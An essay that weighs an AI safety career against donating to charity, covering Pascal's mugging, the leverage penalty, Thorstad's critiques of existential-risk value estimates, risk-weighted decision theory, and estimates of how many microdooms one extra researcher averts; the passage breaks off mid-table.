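In 2012 Karnofsky assessed the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute's supporters often told him that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging and examined how likely the institute was to succeed.

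The institute wanted to develop a theory for building "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit what humans want. Karnofsky had three main objections:

- Suppose 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the design of a Friendly AI and someone then switched it on. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because no experiment would have tested the theory first.
- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent that pursues a goal. He thought it could be a tool, like Google Maps, which shows you a route and leaves the driving to you. (Companies now sell AI agents that act on their own, so tools are no longer the obvious default.)
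- The plan made sense only if AI suddenly leapt far ahead of existing software. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out irrelevant or unimportant above 90%.

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. It had few impressive endorsements, had passed up chances to test its abilities, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was about $541,000. He thought its work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that if it did have an effect, it would raise the risk.

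In the same post he described reducing existential risk as a fairly promising area for philanthropy, so he was not dismissing the danger. GiveWell (2010) had already published the view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk and MIRI. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, he became chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and left in April 2024 to work on the international security risks of advanced AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Someone who still believed everything in the 2011 post could have made the same move, since the formula shrinks an estimate because its error is large, and people can reduce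 that error by studying the problem.

### The leverage penalty

Karnofsky bases his prior on experience of what actions achieve. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky derives his by counting people, using an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. If ten people decide the fate of a trillion, only ten in a trillion can be in that position. So before you know anything about yourself, your chance of being one of them must fall in proportion as the number of people affected rises. Yudkowsky calls this reduction a leverage penalty. It stops the mugger from improving his offer by adding people, because each extra person makes it less likely that you could be the one to save them all.

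Applying the penalty rigidly makes you dismiss strong evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers, but his victim still won't pay. The victim would need more evidence than any brain can take in to believe that he can save a googolplex of people (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Days later he rejects a colleague's theory of dark energy, although it fits all the data, because it would allow our descendants to create a googolplex of people and so give today's humans too much influence.

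The numbers in our own universe are small enough for evidence to overcome the low prior. Yudkowsky guesses, very loosely, that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being among the few who settle the fate of all those future lives at around one in 10⁶⁸. Evidence that doubles the odds 226 times would be enough, and he thinks you get it by looking around the room. Hardly any of those future lives would see what you see, so the view identifies you as someone living on Earth before life spreads to those galaxies.

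He then considers someone who is special even among humans, such as one of 10,000 people who contribute substantially to a project that saves the galaxies. Being such a person is only ten million times rarer than being human, so it takes about 23 more doublings. He suggests that the experience of giving money to such a project can provide them.

This last step is weak. Remembering that you donated or accepted a job shows that you are one of the people who tried, but not whether your project will save the world or achieve nothing. The difference you personally make depends on which kind of project you joined.

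Yudkowsky also describes a softer version, in which the man hands over the five dollars after seeing the hole in the sky. If he began with one chance in *N* of saving *N* people, and the hole is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest, then the expected number of lives saved by paying is now a billion, whatever *N* is. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever but knew of no better prior. He called the problem wide open.

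He thought applying the penalty to real charities was probably a bad idea, but it is a useful way to think about the career. Suppose one person out of the eight billion alive will decide whether the rest survive. If you know nothing about yourself, you have one chance in eight billion of being that person, so you save one life in expectation. To match the donor's 160 lives, you need evidence that you are 160 times better placed than a random human being. Knowing that the decisive person was one of a group of 50 million that included you would be enough. To claim a microdoom, you would have to narrow the group to a million.

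### What one safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the other number in the calculation, *V*, the value at stake. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that leading calculations overstate how much future value a reduction in risk would secure. The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

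He begins with Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The claim refers to the total risk over the ten million centuries that the Earth might stay habitable. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to average less than about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. A cut in total risk that looks tiny therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, and that fall has to last for ages that nobody alive can do much to control.

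Thorstad considers it more realistic to ask what people gain by reducing the risk in their own century. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Humanity has an 80% chance of getting through the first, a 64% chance of getting through two, and so on. The sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... gives an expected four centuries' worth of value. Removing this century's risk entirely, while leaving later risks unchanged, raises the sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., or five centuries' worth.

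| Risk in every century | Expected centuries | With this century's risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 |

Making this century perfectly safe adds one century to humanity's expected future, however high the risk is. If the world stays very dangerous, those who survive this century will probably die out soon afterwards. This reverses the usual argument that a high p(doom) makes safety work more valuable. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* develops the point at length.

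If the risk stays at 20% per century and each century contains ten billion lives, a career that averts one microdoom gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of five more centuries, which is worth 50,000 lives. Under the assumption of ten quadrillion future lives, the same career was worth ten billion lives. Thorstad's correction therefore removes 99.9995% of the career's value, but the remainder is still more than 300 times what the donor achieves.

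Other projects fare worse. Thorstad reworks a published estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. The most favorable original model put the cost at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life gained. If the total risk is 20% per century and the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He puts the cost for the best health charities at about $100 per year of life.

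He also questions whether future populations will be large. Women worldwide now have an average of about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and demographers expect the population to peak by 2100. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, one projection he cites gives 20 to 30 billion future lives in total, even with no risk of extinction. Settling space would not necessarily bring the total back up to the larger estimates. In a model by Tarsney, where humans settle the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, working to prevent extinction beats a health programme if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If colonists instead spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

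### If the danger passes

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant but will soon fall from its current high level to a very low one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. He considers it the best way to reconcile a high risk today with an astronomical value for reducing it, but thinks the evidence for it is poor.

If the hypothesis is true, reducing risk this century is worth far more. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every century after that. Humanity can then expect about a million more centuries if it survives this one, so removing this century's risk is worth 200,000 centuries instead of one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends the hypothesis in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that very advanced AI might nearly eliminate the chance of human extinction.

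Bentham's Bulldog and the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell think the hypothesis matters even if it is unlikely. A 1% chance that it is true would make removing this century's risk worth about 2,000 centuries, so Thorstad can't dismiss it by calling the arguments for it inconclusive.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, asks where the 1% comes from. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would give it a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰. People can think up countless detailed, mutually exclusive stories about the far future, so nearly all of them must have very low probabilities. Anyone who gives one of them 1% therefore has to argue for it.

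The time of perils story is detailed in just this way. In the versions behind the largest estimates, Thorstad finds four claims:

1. The risk of extinction is startlingly high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
2. It will fall quickly, within a few centuries.
3. It will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
4. It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

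He doubts that the four together obviously deserve a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000.

Thorstad adds that longtermists can't make this move every time somebody challenges a premise. Suppose a microdoom is worth ten billion lives if four independent claims are all true, and nothing otherwise. If each claim has a 1% chance of being true, the expected value is 100 lives, fewer than the donor saves.

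Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works and had used the 1% as an illustration for readers who already found it reasonable. He thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols. He added that, as he remembered it, the published paper he was answering had not argued that the probability was negligible.

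Yetter-Chappell and Thorstad disagree less than they seem to. Yetter-Chappell is right that an unlikely hypothesis can decide the matter, and Thorstad is right that somebody has to defend the probability. In the example above, the hypothesis adds as much value as Thorstad's whole steady-risk future if its chance of being true is only one in 200,000. To keep *V* small, Thorstad needs a probability well below that, and the word "inconclusive" doesn't establish one. He uses his four claims to argue that the probability could be that low, but he gives no number of his own.

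### Doubting the future and doubting yourself

None of Thorstad's corrections changes the number of people alive today, so someone who accepts all of them can still think that averting a microdoom is worth 8,000 present lives. A mistake about the difference one person makes distorts the estimate far more, as the last column shows.

| What you count | Lives from one microdoom | Lives if *d* is a thousand times smaller |
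|---|---|---|
| Ten quadrillion future lives | 10 billion | 10 million |
| Five centuries of ten billion lives | 50,000 | 50 |
| 30 billion future lives | 30,000 | 30 |
| People alive now | 8,000 | 8 |

In the last column, only the first row exceeds the donor's figure, and that is the row Thorstad disputes. A rough estimate of *d* is enough to favor the career for people who expect a vast future, but those who don't, and who start from one microdoom, need *d* to be right to within a factor of about 50.

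The biological programme gives one reason to doubt the estimates. On the most favorable figures, its $250 billion would lower the risk of extinction by 200 microdooms, at $1.25 billion each. At that price, the donor's $800,000 would avert less than a thousandth of a microdoom, equivalent to about five present lives. The first people in a small field may achieve much more per dollar than a huge programme does on average, but supporters of the career argument have to show that they do.

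Uncertainty alone doesn't lower the expected value. Suppose you have no idea where your *d* lies between one in ten thousand and one in ten billion, and you give equal weight to each of the seven powers of ten in that range. The average is about 16 microdooms, or 127,000 present lives, and about nine tenths of it comes from the guess of one in ten thousand. Karnofsky's objection applies to that guess, because a one-in-seven chance of being so influential is a strong claim about yourself that being unsure does not support.

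## The view that it matters to make a difference oneself

Suppose you trust the estimates and give small probabilities their full weight. If your personal difference is 50 microdooms, joining AI safety saves 400,000 present lives in expectation, but you have a 99.995% chance of making no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. Some people accept both numbers and still turn the career down because they want their own work to help someone.

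One EA Forum commenter describes this as a wish about their life as a whole. Part of them would like their career to probably make things much better and probably not make them much worse. They would be reluctant to accept Pascal's original wager even if the religion had a 1% chance of being true and no rivals, because it demands a large share of a person's life. That chance is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, so probability discounting doesn't explain their reluctance.

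### Buchak's way of being cautious

Many people prefer $50 for certain to a coin toss for $100. Economists usually explain this by saying that the second $50 is worth less to you than the first. That explanation is harder to apply to saving lives, since the second person you save matters as much as the first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different explanation. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes a rule called risk-weighted expected utility, which lets you value every life equally and still be cautious. Her example is a trip to the beach that is worth 2 to you in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. You can work out its expected value in steps:

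1. You are certain to get at least 2.
2. You have an 80% chance of getting at least 1 more, which adds 0.8.
3. You have a 40% chance of getting another 3 on top of that, which adds 1.2.

The total is 4. A cautious person cares more about the worst case and shrinks the weights on the improvements. If you square the weights, 80% becomes 64% and 40% becomes 16%, and the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 + 0.48, or 3.12. Buchak thinks rational people can use different weightings or leave the probabilities unchanged, which gives the ordinary expected value. Squaring is fairly cautious, since you would need a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people before you gave up saving ten for certain.

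### Caution about yourself and caution about the world

This rule gives opposite answers about the career depending on what you count. Suppose you count only the lives you save yourself. The worst case is zero, and you have a 50-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion. Squaring that chance gives 2.5 in a billion, so the career is worth 20 lives, fewer than the 160 the donor saves for certain.

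Now suppose you count everyone who survives, whoever saved them. If the baseline risk is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving without you and an 80.005% chance with you. Squaring these gives 64% and 64.008%. The difference, multiplied by eight billion, is 640,000 lives.

| What you are cautious about | Value of the career | Value of the donor's gift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (expected value) | 400,000 lives | 160 lives |
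| The difference you make | 20 lives | 160 lives |
| How many people survive | 640,000 lives | 160 lives at most |

You want to avoid a wasted career if you are cautious about the difference you make yourself. But if your caution is about what happens to the world, you want to avoid extinction, and working on AI safety is like extra insurance against it.

Milder caution about the difference you make yourself doesn't rule out the career. If you raise the probabilities to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring them, the career is worth about 2,800 lives, which is more than the donor achieves. But at one microdoom, the same weighting makes the career worth only eight lives.

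Under caution about the world, the career is worth less as the baseline risk rises. With squared weights, it is worth 400,000 lives at a baseline risk of 50%, the same as its expected value, and 80,000 at 90%. If the catastrophe were certain without you, the career would be worth 20 lives, because every survivor would then be someone you had saved.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

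In these calculations, extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, adds a future in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
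| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to an imaginary Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. The chance of the long happy future rises by about one in ten billion, and the chance of the long miserable one rises by about one in a trillion. In expectation, the donation is worth about a billion happy years.

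Pettigrew then raises the probabilities to the power of 1.5. After this weighting, the gain for the happy future counts as about 5 in ten trillion and the gain for the miserable future as about 15 in ten trillion. The donation now does more harm than good, and the best choice is the Quiet End Foundation, an imaginary charity that works towards a painless end to humanity.

Pettigrew argues that even people who don't mind risk may have to accept this. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where a fall would injure everyone. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because a person who might seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are cautious, so the same principle may favour the Quiet End Foundation.

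Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, dispute that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They add that the case for doing so is weaker still for future people, because our choices affect which people will exist. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* also rejects the claim that respect for future people requires us to avoid risk on their behalf.

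One reader, commenting on *Longtermism, risk and extinction*, the forum version of Pettigrew's paper, said that ordinary people would think you insane if you proposed destroying the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of a terrible future. Pettigrew replied that expected utility theory also gives unintuitive answers about the far future. He does not want anyone to change their giving because of his argument, and says he doesn't know what its overall conclusion is.

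The result also depends heavily on Pettigrew's guess about how likely the miserable future is. If it were a third as likely as he assumes, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice at the same level of caution. He agreed that the answer is reasonably sensitive to this number, though a more cautious person would favour extinction at lower probabilities. By his own calculations, the fund also soon becomes the better choice at that level of caution if each charity spends some of its money on making any surviving future better. Some AI safety work has that aim, since a permanent tyranny also counts as an existential catastrophe. His argument has little force against people who count only those now alive, because they leave out the billion years of misery.

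### Rio and Renzo

Being cautious about the difference you make yourself has problems even when extinction is the worst outcome. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) examines whether wanting to make a difference oneself is compatible with benevolence, defined as preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better. In one example, two people pass a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. The person worse placed to help jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer. Someone who takes a safety job that a better candidate would have filled may be making the same mistake.

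You can avoid that mistake by measuring how much better things go because of your choice, as your personal difference does. But being cautious about that number can still lead you to a worse choice. In a version of another of their examples, a coin toss decides how many people survive:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| You do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and ten people will survive on heads and none on tails if you do nothing. Option A saves ten more people either way. Option B saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails. If you value each option by the difference you make, and square the probabilities, B is worth a quarter of 21, or 5.25, so you choose A. Yet B stochastically dominates A, because it gives the world an even chance of 10 or 21 survivors, while A gives it an even chance of 10 or 20.

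The problem gets worse when several people reason this way. Greaves and her co-authors describe two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. With numbers chosen to suit the squared weighting, each safe project saves 150 people, and each risky one has an equal chance of saving nobody or 400. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed.

Rio and Renzo each value the risky project at 100 lives, a quarter of the 400 it might save, so both choose the safe one. Together they save 300 people. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved 400 for certain. They know all this in advance and agree about what is good, so Greaves and colleagues blame their preferences for the loss. The loss falls on the 100 people who die as a result. Rio and Renzo may not regret their choices, since one of them would have saved nobody if both had taken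 the risk.

They could fix this by being cautious about what they achieve together. But then it is hard to say why the group should contain only the two of them. If it contains everyone, they are close to caring about how the world goes, which is what the objection to the career was supposed to avoid. (Whether safety researchers are in a similar position depends on how their contributions combine, which a later section discusses.)

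People can also dislike not knowing the odds. Many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. This preference seems to favour health charities, because researchers have measured what they achieve, while nobody has measured what a safety career achieves. But Greaves and her co-authors show that it can also lead people to save fewer lives. Suppose two people each choose one of the urns to draw from. One wins with a black ball and the other with a red ball, and a win saves ten people with the known urn or eleven with the unknown one. Two draws from the same urn always produce the same ball, so if both people choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins. Together they are therefore certain to save eleven people if both choose the unknown urn, but only ten if both avoid it.

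### A difference compared with what

Any measure of the difference you make needs a baseline. In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) is very sympathetic to people who are cautious about the difference they make, but rejects the usual version of the view, which compares every option with a default such as doing nothing or carrying on as you are.

The choice of default can reverse the answer. Measured from doing nothing, the career was worth 20 lives and the donor's gift 160. But suppose someone already works in AI safety and measures from there. If she leaves to become a donor, she will almost certainly save 160 people, but there is a 50-in-a-million chance that eight billion people will die because she left. Squared weighting now makes leaving about 800,000 lives worse than staying. The donor and the researcher should therefore both stay in their current roles, even if they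 have the same abilities and values.

St Jules also worries that the view could stop people from doing anything. Almost any action has remote side effects, such as a slight change in the weather. Suppose a coin will be flipped, and there will be a tornado on heads if you do nothing and on tails if you act. The chance of a tornado is the same either way. But if you are cautious about the difference you make, you give more weight to the tornado you might cause than to the one you might prevent, so you do nothing. The donor's gift has side effects too, and nobody can be certain that its net effect is to save 160 lives.

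He suggests several repairs. One gives less than full weight to both very large gains and very large losses, which makes it more likely to favour work with near-term benefits. Another compares every option with every other and treats none as the default. This second repair can favour long shots even more strongly than expected value does, because giving up a long shot means risking an enormous loss.

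### How caution changes the ranking of causes

These examples use invented numbers. Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) applies several kinds of caution to estimates for real and hypothetical projects. The table gives some of its scores, which are powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units can differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within each column.

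| Project | Expected value | Caution about your own difference | Caution about the world | Caution about the world and unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project on existential risk | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer project on existential risk | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two projects on existential risk in this table have effects that last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. They rank highest on expected value, but they fall to the bottom if you are moderately cautious about the difference you make yourself. With moderate caution about how the world turns out, the risky project still ranks first unless you also dislike unknown odds.

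Duffy gives a test that readers can apply to themselves. Suppose you would give up saving ten people for certain only if you had at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. On her figures for caution about the difference you make yourself, you would then not donate to any of the existential risk projects she considered. Squaring is much more cautious, since it requires a 10% chance.

This does not apply directly to the career in the earlier calculations. Raising probabilities to a power of about 1.3 meets the 3% test, and a career at 50 microdooms would then still be worth around 18,000 lives. A project that could only help would never score below zero. Duffy's projects do because they could also cause harm, which the simple version of the career leaves out.

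Caution about the difference you make yourself also changes rankings among ordinary causes. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success has about the same expected value as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Low to moderate caution cuts the campaign's value relative to the foundation's by at least half. Duffy warns that many of her inputs are guesses and that the results apply only to small donations made at one time.

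She also asks what counts as making a difference. The negative scores for existential risk in the third column are based on the assumption that a project does good only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. You could instead count the reduction in risk as the achievement. The safer project then keeps its score of 4, even for someone who strongly dislikes unknown odds. On this view, a safety researcher who lowers the risk by 50 microdooms has achieved something, even if humanity would have survived anyway.

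### A preference about your own life

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who want to make a difference want a more meaningful life. If you pay for bednets that save hundreds of children, you have done something significant, but if you devote yourself to preventing extinction and change nothing, your sacrifice may seem pointless. They find this feeling natural, but doubt that it is coherent for someone who finds meaning in benevolence, since acting on it can lead that person to do less good.

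This criticism doesn't apply to a person who wants to see the results of their work and admits that the wish is partly about themselves. Greaves and her co-authors leave open whether considerations other than benevolence matter. The wish isn't evidence that a safety career does less good, and it gives a foundation no reason to refuse to fund one. But it does give the person a reason to reject the fifth premise of the career argument, that you should choose the career with the higher expected value.

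How good a reason the wish to make a difference oneself is depends on how much other people lose when someone acts on it. If working on AI safety would avert 50 microdooms, choosing the charities instead means giving up about 400,000 lives in expectation. Others lose nothing by that choice if the chance of averting doom is only one in 50 million. Many people think morality lets you keep some of your life for your own projects, but that freedom is harder to claim the more others lose.

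Some apparent self-regard belongs in the estimate of *d*, because a person who needs to see results may lose motivation and work badly, or burn out and leave. Suppose you would have averted 50 microdooms, spread evenly over forty years, but you quit after five years. You avert about 6 microdooms, equivalent to 50,000 lives. That is still far more than the donor saves, so burnout alone doesn't defeat the argument at these odds, though it could for someone who started close to the break-even point.

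A safety researcher can also be sure of doing some good outside work. If it costs $5,000 to save a life, giving $5,000 a year to the best charities for forty years saves 40 people. With squared weights, the donor still comes out ahead, because the 40 lives saved for certain and a research career worth 20 add up to 60, compared with the donor's 160. But the donations would be enough to make safety work acceptable to someone who mainly wants to avoid having helped nobody.

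You could also compromise, as the forum commenter suggests, and give AI safety only part of your career. If your effect is proportional to the time you spend, four years of a forty-year career would avert 5 microdooms, worth 40,000 lives. You could spend the other thirty-six years as a donor and save 144 people for certain. The main difficulty is that four years may barely be enough to learn the job.

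## How much one more person changes the risk

So far, the value of *d*, your personal difference, has been either someone else's estimate or an assumed round number. Published estimates run from a hundredth of a microdoom to nearly 300 microdooms. At the bottom of that range, a safety career saves 80 present lives in expectation, half as many as the donor saves. At the top, it saves more than two million. People often disagree about whether the career is a sensible bet because they disagree about where in this range *d* falls.

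### Breaking the number into factors

Nobody can observe *d*, so people estimate it by multiplying several quantities that are easier to guess. *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, an early post on the EA Forum, came with a calculator that asked three questions:

1. How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do?
2. What share of the bad outcomes would people avert by doubling the number of safety workers?
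3. How many people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems exist?

You multiply the first two answers and divide by the third. If you answer 10%, 10% and 10,000, you get one in a million, or one microdoom.

The post compares the result with one in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so a career with much worse odds than that probably wastes your share of that influence. The donor comparison is far stricter, requiring odds of one in 50 million.

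One reader objected that early workers achieve the most, because some research has to happen in sequence and adding many people at the end can't speed it up. The reply was that the calculator leaves this out, but accounting for it would probably change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

The calculator also leaves out how good you are at the work and whether someone else would have done it. With those two included, the estimate is:

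> *d* = baseline risk × share of the risk removed by doubling the field × your share of a doubling × personal fit × chance that nobody else would have done the work

Personal fit is your output compared with the average worker's, and the last factor falls as your replaceability rises.

Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, each doubling of the field removes 5% of whatever risk remains, and 1,100 people already work in it. Doubling the field takes 1,100 newcomers, but the first reduces the risk more than the last, so the first contributes about 1/760 of the doubling's effect. Multiplying 10% by 5% by 1/760 gives 6.6 microdooms. If you are an average worker and there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have done your work, *d* is about 2 microdooms.

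### How likely the catastrophe is

Forecasts of the first factor vary enormously. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* collects most of the ones below. Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting world events, and Samotsvety is a forecasting group.

| Who | Probability | What they were forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of a report by Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | From 0.00002% to over 77% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
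| Superforecasters, 2023 | 0.3%, then 1% after discussion | The same |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | The same |
| Thousands of AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | An AI catastrophe |

Carlsmith put the risk at 5% when he wrote the report and later raised his estimate to above 10%. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the questions, since an AI takeover that left people alive would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. But the experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question, and the experts' estimate was still eight times as high.

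All these forecasts are at least three years old. 80,000 Hours thinks later evidence probably points to a higher risk, because very powerful AI now seems closer and people may have less time to prepare.

If the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers is right, however, the entire risk is only a fifth of a microdoom, and nobody can avert more than that. If the risk is 0.38%, or 3,800 microdooms, 1,100 people who eliminated all of it would avert an average of about 3.5 each.

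Someone who doesn't know which forecast to believe can average them, because *d* rises in proportion to the risk if the other factors stay fixed. The average of 0.38% and 25% is almost 13%, so a person has to be quite confident in the low forecasts before this factor alone makes the career look poor. But the other factors may not stay fixed if someone's forecast is high because they think the problem is hopeless.

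### Why the next person adds less than the average

In 2022, Jordan Taylor made a table of what a safety career would be worth under different opinions about AI and the future. Taylor concluded that you would need an unusual combination of confident beliefs to think the career had little value: that plenty of people will work on safety, that their work will almost certainly be useless, and that humanity will very probably die out soon anyway. Much of the value in the table comes from future people, which helps to explain why the career still looks valuable under so many pessimistic assumptions.

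Taylor estimated the chance that the whole research community averts disaster and divided it by the expected number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution, but someone choosing a career needs to know the marginal contribution, which is what the next person adds. A community of 500 surely has much more than half the chance of averting disaster that a community of 1,000 has, because the first people can choose the most promising problems and later arrivals are more likely to duplicate work or take on less useful projects.

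Taylor then added a correction for diminishing returns, which fits a curve to an estimate of how much the chance of averting disaster would fall if the community halved. If 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance and 500 would have a 7% chance, the average researcher contributes 100 microdooms. The second 500 contribute 60 each on average, and on this kind of curve the next person to join adds only about 38.

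Another commenter doubted that anyone could know the shape of the curve. One brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving the problem alone, while an organisation built around that person might have a good chance. In that case, some later recruits would add more than earlier ones. This is a fair objection to treating any smooth curve as fact, but it doesn't justify using the average contribution to estimate what one more person would add. A newcomer who claims to add more than the average has to explain what the existing team is missing and why they can supply it.

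### Jurkovic's three models

Nikola Jurkovic's estimates, used in earlier sections, come from three simple models. All three models assume that the risk from AI is above 20% and that about 350 people work on safety.

The first is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. Jurkovic assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. His answer of 49 microdooms matches this formula, where *R*(*n*) is the reduction achieved by *n* workers:

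> *R*(*n*) = 0.2 × ln(1 + *n*) ÷ ln(100,001)

With 350 workers, *R* is about 10.2 percentage points. One more worker raises it by 0.0049 points, or 49 microdooms. This is about a sixth of the average worker's share, which is 10.2 points divided by 350, or about 290 microdooms.

The formula gives high estimates for small fields. It implies that the first 350 people achieve half of what 100,000 could, and that the first person alone lowers the risk by 1.2 points. Its estimates are much less sensitive to the ideal size of the field, which nobody knows. Even if it took ten million people to achieve the 20 points, the next worker would still avert 35 microdooms.

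In the second model, the risk falls in a straight line by 10 percentage points as the workforce grows from 350 to 10,000, so each of the 9,650 newcomers lowers it by about 10 microdooms.

The third model accounts for unequal contributions. Jurkovic assumes that the existing 350 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that the top 10% of them account for 90% of that reduction.

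| Position in the field | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| Median | 31 |
| 80th percentile | 106 |
| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is higher than what nine tenths of the workers achieve. If the top 35 people account for 90% of the reduction, they avert about 2,600 microdooms each, and the other 315 avert about 32 each.

The 286 is 10 points divided by 350 people, so it is an average and has the same fault as Taylor's original figure. The logarithmic model implies nearly the same total for those 350 people but only 49 for the next person. Quoting 286 as the value of joining therefore credits the new person with the average share of work that others have already done.

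### How many people already work on it

The field has grown a great deal since Jurkovic made these estimates. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and it cites an analysis that put the number at 1,100 in 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work.

The total is probably too low, because it includes only people at organisations that the analyst identified as working on AI safety. The analyst counted 10 technical staff at one Berkeley centre, but a member of the centre said it had about 18. The count also left out Chinese groups and university researchers who don't call their work AI safety. One tracker, which uses a language model to sort safety papers, linked only 150 of its 954 papers for 2026 to the dedicated organisations and funders it follows. 80,000 Hours therefore guesses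 that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them work on power-seeking AI.

The closest thing to a count for 2026 is an informal figure of around 2,000. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post from April, uses this figure, which its author had heard in several separate conversations.

| People in the field | What the next person averts in Jurkovic's logarithmic model |
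|---|---|
| 350 | 49 microdooms |
| 1,100 | 16 microdooms |
| 2,000 | 9 microdooms |
| 5,000 | 3.5 microdooms |

The technical side of AI safety grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate it doubles in under four years, so someone who joins now will do much of their work in a more crowded field. Growth could also speed up, since 2,000 to 2,500 people may finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026.

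### A deliberately low estimate

Hazem Hassan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, published an estimate in April 2026 to help him choose between AI safety and starting companies to fund charity. Using inputs he thought were pessimistic, he still found that a safety career was worth $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, or 3,400 lives at his figure of $4,000 per life saved. He assumed about 90 billion present and future lives were at stake, so *d* is only about 0.04 microdooms.

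That is more than a thousand times lower than Jurkovic's 49. The two estimates differ on three main inputs:

| Input | Hassan | Jurkovic's logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by a doubling | 0.0375 percentage points (5% of a 0.75% risk) | 1.2 percentage points |
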